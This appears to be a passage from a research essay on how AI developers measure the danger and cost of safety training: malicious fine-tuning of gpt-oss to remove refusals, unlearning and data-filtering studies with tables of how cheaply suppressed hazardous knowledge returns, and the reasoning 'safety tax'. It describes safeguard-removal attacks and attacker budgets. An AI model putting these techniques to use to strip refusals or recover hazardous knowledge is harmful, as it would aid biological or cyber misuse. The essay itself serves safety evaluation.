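Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access, which had helped in biology, was of little use. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such skills before release.

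Other elicitation methods added at most four points. One was to train the model on successful solutions from an early version of o3. As with the password-locked models, better demonstrations might achieve more, and a later model could supply them while the weights of gpt-oss are still available.

An attacker can also keep trying. The standard score allowed 12 attempts at each challenge. Wallace and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts if they were working on their own machines, searching public code for weaknesses. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably give them away, so the number of attempts they can make depends on the kind of attack as well as on their money.

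### Recovering an ability and teaching a new one

The two aims of the training correspond to two ways of raising a score. Ending refusals recovers an ability that the model already has. Training on biology or hacking can teach it something new. Suppose the released model scores *R* on a test, the same model without refusals scores *N*, and the model with both kinds of training scores *T*. Then

*total gain = T − R = (N − R) + (T − N)*

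The first bracket is recovery and the second is mostly teaching, although specialised training can also draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The second bracket also includes any gains from better use of the web, where the model looks up answers it didn't know.

OpenAI had versions of the model for both *N* and *T*. METR had asked it to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability, and the published study includes results for a version with only its refusals removed. On Gryphon Free Response, much of the gain was probably recovery. OpenAI found that every version without refusals seemed able to bring together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, with or without specialised training. On the other three biology tests, the released model seldom refused, so any gains there must have come mainly from the extra training and browsing.

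A hazard tester can ignore the difference, because the tester only needs to know whether the assumed attacker can reach the threshold, and *T* is enough to determine that. If an attacker spends a million dollars and gets a model that can help make a weapon, the danger is the same whether or not the ability was in the weights beforehand.

An alignment-tax account has to separate recovered ability from newly taught ability. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 50 on a useful task before safety training and 40 afterwards, a tax of 10 points. Undoing some excessive caution raises the score to 46, and training on the task then raises it to 56. The recovered fraction appears to be 1.6, as if safety training had improved the model. But the same task training would have raised the original model's score too, perhaps from 50 to 60. The loss would then still be 4 points, the same as before either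 model was trained on the task.

It also doesn't help if the developer sells the version that scores 56. Customers get a better product than the original, but they could have had one that scored 60. Teaching can therefore make up for a tax without showing that the tax was small.

The difference does matter to a hazard tester who wants to know how many people could reach the threshold. Getting a model to stop refusing requires little knowledge of biology, but creating good training data on a dangerous subject requires an expert. Wallace and colleagues note that creating some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so they treat their result as an upper bound on how much the model could help novices.

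That reasoning assumes that novices do their own training. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They point out that a capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model, so that ordinary users only have to download it. The relevant budget is then that of the most capable actor willing to share a modified model.

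Such a person need not intend any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI treated that case as outside the threat model, so the verdict on gpt-oss doesn't cover it.

### Rival models with smaller budgets

OpenAI also wanted to know gpt-oss's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it would add to what was already available. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing another adds little risk. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

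Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss and not its rivals, which weakens the comparison. For the rivals, they used prompts that get round refusals, and they included a commercial research tool, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see what web access might add. On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss could also browse the web, while the three rivals could not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they are underestimating what the rivals could do at worst, and explain that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model.

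The direction of the error is fairly clear. Let *G(b)* be the score of gpt-oss after a budget of *b*, and let *V(b)* be the score of the best rival after the same budget. An attacker with a million dollars can spend it on whichever model is best, so the marginal risk at that budget depends on

*G(b) − V(b)*

The study compares *G(b)* with something close to *V(0)*. Since *V(b)* cannot be lower than *V(0)*, the measured gap is at least as large as the real one. If anything, this error overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to favour their own model, and reasoned that a rival that still scored higher would really be more capable.

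The score for gpt-oss may also be too low. The researchers list small training sets, simple tools and the possibility that further training on general text could restore knowledge they had filtered out. If a better attacker could raise *G(b)* by ten points and *V(b)* by only two, the real gap would be larger than the measured one. Part of the argument also compares the released gpt-oss with the released rivals, at roughly equal and very small budgets. Two models with equal scores at those budgets could differ after a million dollars of training, because one may be easier to train.

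A fair test would give each serious rival model the same training as gpt-oss and compare the best results. Few developers would pay for this, since there are three rivals and each would need a seven-figure budget. They also can't reuse OpenAI's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not release those weights. They could spend less by fine-tuning only the strongest rival, or by giving every model the same small budget and checking whether the gap between them grows.

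Marginal risk can also mislead when developers release one model after another. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so every release looks acceptable while the total danger keeps rising. Tse and colleagues warn of this, as do Wallace and colleagues, who recommend considering absolute risk as well. A fixed threshold such as High guards against this, provided that the developer doesn't move the threshold.

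### The same experiment as a measure of cost

Wallace and colleagues found that further training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while maintaining the model's ability on benchmarks such as the science test GPQA. If safety training had suppressed much of the model's general ability along with the dangerous answers, ending the refusals should have restored some of it, and GPQA scores should have risen noticeably. Wallace and colleagues report no such rise. This suggests that the alignment tax from learning to refuse was small, though they did not set out to measure one and do not draw this inference.

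Other results support this. The released model seldom refused on three of the four biology tests and never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so refusals would have done little to hinder harmless work of that kind. OpenAI also reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations. The model could apparently refuse questions about biological weapons and still be useful on ordinary medical ones.

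The score of 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response should count little or not at all toward the alignment tax, because OpenAI intended the model to lose that ability. A biosecurity researcher who legitimately needs such answers might count the loss as part of the tax, but most users would not.

This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement. The study gives no score for gpt-oss before its safety training, so nobody can calculate the tax or the recovered fraction. If safety training had erased some general ability instead of hiding it behind refusals, the GPQA score would also have stayed level when the refusals ended. GPQA consists of exam questions that a model has little reason to refuse, so a model could keep its full score and still annoy customers by declining harmless requests that sound dangerous.

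*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and retains its general capability, including its fluency and usefulness. By that definition, the anti-refusal training of gpt-oss succeeded. Removing the refusals left benchmark scores intact, which looks reassuring in alignment-tax accounting but also means that an attacker would end up with a fully working model.

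### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, have since written a joint framework (Tse and colleagues) that calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". The framework also recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, which is close to the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

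Under the framework, models more capable than the best closed ones should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models well below the frontier need only lighter measures. This saves money where the marginal risk is probably small. But a developer has to know how capable its model is before choosing how hard to test it, and a lightly tested model may appear less capable than it is. Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

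Z.AI handled the uncertainty differently with GLM-5.3, by staging the release. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging a release gives outsiders time to find abilities the developer missed while the developer can still withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues, who describe the release, don't specify whether the safety evaluations included a maliciously fine-tuned version.

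Other open-weight developers have disclosed less about the attackers they test against. Zhang examined the published safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026 and found that descriptions of threat actors varied widely in detail. Most of the detailed descriptions came from companies with closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published such descriptions, even though attackers can freely modify their models.

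Neither a missing policy nor a recommendation establishes whether a developer ran the tests. The test reports on Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 would have to show whether Meta, Moonshot AI and Mistral fine-tuned those models in this way before release. A refusal rate for the released version would not be enough. A report comparable to OpenAI's would include scores for a version without refusals and for one with specialised training, along with the resources of the assumed attacker. It would improve on OpenAI's if it also gave the sum actually spent and the danger threshold, and if at least one rival model had received the same training.

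## Filtering and unlearning hazardous knowledge so that it stays out

An attacker who removes a model's refusals still gets only the knowledge the model has, so a developer can try to release a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. *Data filtering* leaves hazardous text out of the training data. *Unlearning* trains a finished model to do badly on a hazardous subject while keeping its other abilities. Unlearning is much cheaper, since a developer who finds a gap in a data filter has to repeat the pre-training. With either method, the developer wants the knowledge to be unrecoverable at any budget an attacker can afford.

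### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They measured what remained with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal values.

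The table shows the original model and five of the eight methods. MT-Bench grades long answers, so it also measures fluency.

| Model | Hazard score (%) | After best prompt attack | After best attack on weights or internal values | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
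| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) lowered the hazard score by 44 points. Prompt attacks recovered 2 of those points (5%), and attacks on the model itself recovered 40 (91%). A tester who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was lost, although a tester with the weights would have found that it was only suppressed.

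Che and colleagues report that they could reverse leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the hazard score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps, so some of the highest scores may have taken more than 16 steps.

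The text for that single step came from ordinary, non-hazardous biology papers. As with the password-locked models, training on a harmless subject restored knowledge of a dangerous one.

The exception is TAR, which trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it. The best attack recovered only 8 of the 42 points. But the model could barely write, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable.

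### Leaving the text out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and each processed 550 billion tokens, so differences in their scores should come from the filter.

The filter has up to two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go into the training data. The stricter version, the *strong filter*, discards the rest. The *weak filter* does the same for the main phase of training. For a shorter final phase, which has more scientific text, it passes documents with two or more of the terms to a small language model, which selects the ones to keep.

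| Model | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | Hazard score, multiple choice | Hazard score, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

The multiple-choice scores cover only part of WMDP's biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, and O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868, the filtered models still beat guessing by 9 or 10 points. When the researchers hid the options and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability, the filtered models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing.

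The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers from the collection used to write WMDP's test questions. The hazard scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same training. It also lost its protection after training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which did not change the filtered models' hazard scores.

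The strength of this result depends on the criterion. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research organisation that led the project, counts a filter as tamper-resistant if the hazard score stays below the unfiltered model's, so a filtered model that had closed 90% of the gap would pass. The unfiltered model was also weak, scoring 43% on the selected questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. The experiment measures how long filtering delays relearning in a small model, and there is no danger threshold for declaring the hazard absent.

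EleutherAI claims that filtering makes a model resistant rather than robust, and doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data. A University of Oxford press release is less careful, quoting Stephen Casper, a co-lead author of the paper, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The quote doesn't specify a training budget, and the model's scores did rise with further training.

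Filtering is also easy to bypass if the attacker can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers fine-tuned the models, after which no combination of defences worked. The researchers point out, though, that an attacker who already has the right documents could simply read them.

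Filtering seems to be better at keeping out facts than at preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and some prompts worked better on it. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn precise scientific knowledge, but can learn to comply with harmful requests from almost any text.

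### Later tests of filtering

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford (2026), who trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. If that trend continues, results from small models understate how well filtering would work on large ones. The paper also cites their work and another 2026 study as showing that filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo than safeguards added after pre-training. But all of these models are far smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

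The evidence from a large model is less encouraging. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were still in line with its general ability. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict the others, but it shows that a developer can filter data and gain little.

Some developers of models trained on genetic and protein sequences instead of text also filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes measuring the compute needed to recover the filtered-out knowledge and checking whether traces of it remain inside the model. If they do, a tester who looks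 only at the model's answers will overestimate how much compute recovery takes.

### Durability as a benefit and a cost

A safeguard that takes more training to undo keeps hazardous knowledge out at larger elicitation budgets, but it also keeps out any useful knowledge it removed. Suppose a filter removes both the virology needed for a weapon and the virology needed for a vaccine, and relearning either takes 300 million tokens. At a budget of 100 million tokens, both are still missing, which is a good result for the hazard test and a loss in the alignment-tax accounting. If relearning took fewer than 100 million tokens, the hazard test would find the weapon knowledge and the accounting would show no loss. This comparison is an inference, since the studies of filtering and unlearning don't measure both effects at the same recovery budget.

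Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give a real example of a number that could be counted as either an elicitation budget or an alignment tax. Using medicine as a stand-in for knowledge that a developer might want to suppress, they filtered medical text from the training data and also trained the model, during pre-training, to get worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. That increase would be a success if medical knowledge were the hazard, but it would also mean that a hospital adapting the model needed that much more text.

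Only selectivity, which means removing the hazardous knowledge and leaving the rest, improves both accounts. Che and colleagues measure it with an unlearning score:

*unlearning score = (drop in hazard score − drop in general score) / (original hazard score − score from guessing)*

The general score is a weighted average of MMLU, MT-Bench and AGIEval (a collection of exam questions), with MT-Bench counting for half. A combined score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the hazard questions and its general score has not dropped. Representation rerouting did best, with 0.96. Its hazard score dropped by 44 points and its general score by about 1. The difference of 43 is divided by 45, the number of points between the original model's hazard score and guessing. TAR scored 0.09.

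These scores are from before any attack, so they measure selectivity at a budget of zero. Using the hazard scores from after the best attack gives an estimate of selectivity at a larger budget. Rerouting then falls from 0.96 to 0.07 and TAR to about −0.09, while RMU scores highest of the eight methods at 0.16. This estimate assumes that the attacks left the general scores unchanged, though they may have raised or lowered them. Even so, none of the methods was both selective and durable. Attacks recovered the hazardous knowledge from the rerouted model within a few steps, and TAR kept it out by damaging nearly everything else.

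Filtering did better on this measure, since the weak filter lowered the MMLU score by only 0.1 points and the average of the four general tests went up. But most questions in those tests have nothing to do with biology, so they barely measure the useful knowledge a filter is most likely to remove.

### What the studies measured of the side loss

Che and colleagues measured general capabilities immediately after unlearning, without trying to recover any lost performance. MMLU scores fell by 1 to 12 points across the eight methods, and each of these losses is an alignment tax at an elicitation budget of zero. They don't report a separate score for harmless biology.

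O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They describe the effect of filtering on their general tests as minor, but they show the biology result only in a chart, without giving the numbers. They left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of the biology test because these overlap with the hazardous subjects, and they also left them out of the test of the remaining subjects. Neither test therefore covers the subjects where a doctor or vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss.

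The filter removed harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even the weak filter, with its second stage, discarded a paper on the causes of Crohn's disease and encyclopedia articles on combining antibiotics and on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Losing the medical documents could matter, but only if the model had no other source for the same facts.

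A more precise filter would reduce this loss. The researchers released models trained with such a filter, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the final phase, but left them out of their main tests. The published results don't show whether removing a tenth as much text would have kept the hazardous knowledge out just as durably.

The closest thing to a budget for recovering useful capabilities was training on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained the weak-filter model and the unfiltered model on the same 35.55 million tokens of these questions, about 12% of the tokens they used to attack the filter, to check that the filtered models weren't just unfamiliar with the format. On the hazard test, both models gained about 2 points, which left the gap at just under 10. On MMLU, both got slightly worse, and the filtered model's deficit grew from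 1 point to 2.

This is weak evidence about harmless biology, because the practice questions covered many subjects and the researchers weren't trying to restore anything. A direct test would train both models on ordinary biology and then measure virology, medical genetics and the hazard. The hazard score would be the most interesting result, because ordinary biology brought the hazardous knowledge back almost at once in the unlearned models, whose weights still contained it. A filtered model should have much less to bring back, but the harmless data O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on consisted of encyclopedia articles and exam questions.

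### Steps, tokens and dollars

The 625-fold difference between 16 steps for unlearning and 10,000 for filtering is not a reliable measure of how much more durable filtering is, because a step can contain any amount of text and the two studies used different models, data and definitions of success.

The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which comes to about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The other costs in the table are rough estimates, scaled by the amount of text processed because the models are similar in size.

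| Attack | Steps | Tokens processed | Compute cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models, shortest run | 1 | Up to 33,000 | About 1 cent | Hazard score up by more than 25 points for six of eight methods |
| Unlearned models, 16-step run | 16 | Up to 66,000 | About 2 cents | Most of the removed knowledge back for most methods |
| Filtered models | Up to 10,000 | 305 million | About $100 | Hazard score up, but still below the unfiltered model's |

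The 16-step run has 16 times as many steps as the shortest run but only about twice as much text. The attack on the filtered models has 625 times as many steps as the 16-step run and more than 4,600 times as many tokens.

Measuring attacks in steps can also make a test look more thorough than it was. O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones, including tests by Tamirisa and others, who developed TAR and used at most 500 steps. The new attack runs for 20 times as many steps, but it uses 16 examples per step, while Tamirisa and others used up to 128. The new attack may therefore have processed only 2.5 times as many examples.

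The filter looks much less impressive when the attack is measured in dollars of compute. The $100 attack didn't fully restore the knowledge, but an attacker could easily afford to continue. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and that a few thousand more would add little to the cost.

They expect data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find expert help, to assemble good training text. The data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. But this expense is a barrier only up to the cost of training a new model from scratch. Training one of these models took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips, or roughly $31,000 at $2 an hour, so an attacker with the skill to do it might find that cheaper than assembling the data.

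The developer's overhead also depends on the unit. The most compute-intensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the number of calculations needed to train a model. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the chip-hours needed to train one model. The 18% figure probably overstates the overhead, because part of the work was simple text search that doesn't need such chips, and one run can serve several models.

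Whether a tester finds a hazard on a $1,000 budget therefore depends on whether the attacker already has the papers. An attacker who has them could pay for about ten times as much training as the researchers tried, and the researchers' results can't show whether the filter would still work after that much training. An attacker who had to commission the papers couldn't start, so a tester would count the hazard as absent. The price of the data also depends on who wants it, because researchers could apply to download the collection used in the experiment.

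Data for relearning harmless knowledge is usually free. WMDP also collected 66,360 ordinary biology papers, and anyone can find textbooks. Even if relearning college biology took as many tokens as relearning the hazardous material, it might cost $100 instead of tens of thousands of dollars. A filter could then be selective in dollars even if it isn't selective in tokens, as long as relearning ordinary biology doesn't also restore the hazardous knowledge.

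## Reasoning ability lost to safety training and won back

Safety training can also damage abilities unrelated to the hazard. The clearest measurements come from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and so do much better at mathematics and science. Developers often build such a model by training an existing assistant to reason, and then train it to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lost in that last stage.

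### What refusal training did to three reasoning models

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each of three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, going through the set five times. The models were s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which all started from Qwen-32B-Instruct.

They tried two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every answer has the same kind of short, fixed thinking and then a flat refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier study, has long chains of reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 is a broader set of 500. The last column gives the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

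| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, the reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the original assistant. The size of the alignment tax depends on the reference model, since the DirectRefusal version scores only 8 points below the original assistant.

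For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report reasoning scores only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and reduced its share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight H200 chips, or about $4 at $3 per chip-hour. The procedure was crude, and a model trained only on harmful questions with short, fixed thinking may learn to think briefly about everything. Huang and colleagues didn't try to recover the reasoning ability, so their figures measure the alignment tax at an elicitation budget of zero and can't show whether the ability was lost or only suppressed.

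### Preventing the loss during safety training

Huang and colleagues suspected that training on SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's reasoning ability so little because a related model had written the answers. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model. They had the model rewrite the safety answers in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the instructions, and trained it on the rest.

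Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5. Training on the rewritten answers left the reasoning score at 48.7 and the average safety score at 96.3, compared with a safety score of 99.5 after ordinary training and 38.3 before any safety training. Rewriting helped much less with another safety dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the reasoning score by 3 points.

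These scores also depend on how many tokens the model may generate. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 per question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7, while the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4. The reasoning model may have reached the limit before finishing some answers. If so, a higher limit would have raised the reference score and perhaps the tax as well.

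Sun and colleagues change the training procedure instead of the data. At each step, the training program calculates a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce the error on a batch of examples. The steps that improve safety may also move the weights in directions that matter for other abilities. Orthogonal gradient projection removes that part of each step:

1. Choose examples of the abilities to protect. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
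2. Calculate a gradient for each of these sets. The two gradients give the protected directions.
3. Calculate the gradient for a batch of safety examples.
4. Subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along the protected directions, and adjust the weights using only what remains.
5. Recalculate the protected directions regularly, because they shift as the weights change. Sun and colleagues did this every 30 steps when the model was imitating sample answers and every 5 steps when it was learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

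If *g* is the safety gradient and *u₁* and *u₂* are the protected directions, made perpendicular to each other and scaled to length one, the training uses

*g′ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂*

In a model with only two weights, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), removing the gradient's component along that direction leaves (0, 4). The model still learns about safety, a little more slowly, and the protected ability shouldn't change.

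That is exact only for infinitely small steps, and it covers only the abilities the developer thought to protect. When Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness alone in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual answers, fell from 3.33 to 1.94, compared with 3.17 when they protected truthfulness alone.

The method prevented much of the loss on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. After both stages of safety training, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 57.67 with projection and 43.25 without, compared with 67.28 originally. Its resistance to harmful requests was somewhat lower with projection, at 94.48 instead of 99.87. The Qwen model scored 63.96 on IFEval with projection and 51.94 without, compared with 64.33 originally. With projection, its resistance was slightly higher, but its MMLU score was 1.5 points lower. Sun and colleagues report no error bars,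 so small differences may be noise.

In one comparison, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data, a common alternative, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

The evidence that projection protects reasoning is thin. On AIME24, the Qwen model scored 9.22% with projection and 8.82% without, a difference of about an eighth of one question. It scored 10.98% when the researchers protected mathematics specifically. But they give no mathematics scores from before safety training, so nobody can calculate the alignment tax. Also, neither model they tested is a reasoning model.

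Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply a related projection to reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They change the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, so safety updates that also help reasoning keep their full effect. They claim that this effectively eliminates the tax. Their mathematical argument again holds only to a first approximation. They also train on reasoning problems, so a fair reference model would need the same training, as with the specialised training of gpt-oss.

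Researchers disagree about whether some safety tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, and notes that earlier methods for reducing the loss still left a slight one. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), however, reports a form of reinforcement learning that improves safety and preserves core reasoning. The 31 points that s1.1-32B lost with DirectRefusal are therefore better evidence about that recipe than about safety training in general.

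### Repairing the weights afterwards

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) propose a method called DG-Hard for repairing a model that fine-tuning has already damaged. It needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, with no examples or further training. They tested it on damage from ordinary fine-tuning for tasks such as answering medical questions, but not on damage from safety training.

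A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. DG-Hard treats each one separately:

1. Subtract the old matrix from the new one to get the change that fine-tuning made.
2. Split the change into simple patterns that add up to it, each with a measured strength. This is a standard operation called singular value decomposition.
3. Estimate how strong a pattern could be if it were only noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength.
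4. Delete every pattern below the cut-off and add the rest back to the old matrix.

The method assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights in a few strong patterns, which hold what the model learns about the task, and many weak ones, which come from random variation between small batches of examples. The weak patterns don't affect performance on the task, so training creates no pressure to remove them, but they can damage other abilities.

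Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each and ran nine other tests on each of the 14 resulting models. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least 3 points and 55 had risen by at least 3. DG-Hard recovered an average of 81% of the losses, calculated with the same formula as the recovered fraction. It kept 73% of the gains on other tests and 97% of the performance on the fine-tuning task. A simpler method, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, recovered 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of the gains.

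In the worst case, medical fine-tuning reduced the Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 93.0 to 1.1. DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss, which puts the repaired score at about 82. The repair took minutes on one chip and used no mathematics examples. A tester who saw only the score of 1.1 could easily have concluded that the ability was gone.

It is unclear whether DG-Hard would work after safety training, because it moves a model back towards its earlier weights. In these experiments, the earlier version was usually safer, so the repair tended to restore refusals as well. The Qwen model refused 96% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on a common-sense task, 81% afterwards and 94.5% after the repair. After safety training, the earlier weights would belong to the less safe model, so the repair could undo the refusals.

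One result suggests that the repair can also weaken refusals. Medical fine-tuning happened to raise the Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 99.5%, but after the repair they fell to 91.5%, below the original rate. The effect on safety training may depend largely on whether that training leaves strong patterns, which DG-Hard keeps, or weak ones. A researcher could easily test this by recreating the DirectRefusal version of s1.1-32B, applying DG-Hard, and measuring both reasoning and harmful answers.

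### Where each method belongs in the accounts

Preventing a loss and repairing it can leave a model with the same final score, but they are counted differently. Gradient projection, a prevention method, raises the aligned score, so it reduces the gross loss before anyone uses the elicitation budget. Its extra 67 minutes of training are part of what Leike calls the development tax. DG-Hard, a repair method, uses part of the elicitation budget to reduce the residual loss and leaves the gross loss unchanged.

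If a model has already lost reasoning ability to safety training, gradient projection can help only if the developer goes back to the earlier weights and repeats the safety training, which takes more than the extra 67 minutes.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the safety data | The model before safety training | The developer | Gross loss |
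| Gradient projection | The weights before safety training, and examples of abilities to protect | The developer | Gross loss |
| DG-Hard or weight averaging | The weights before and after safety training | The developer, or anyone if both sets are public | Residual loss |
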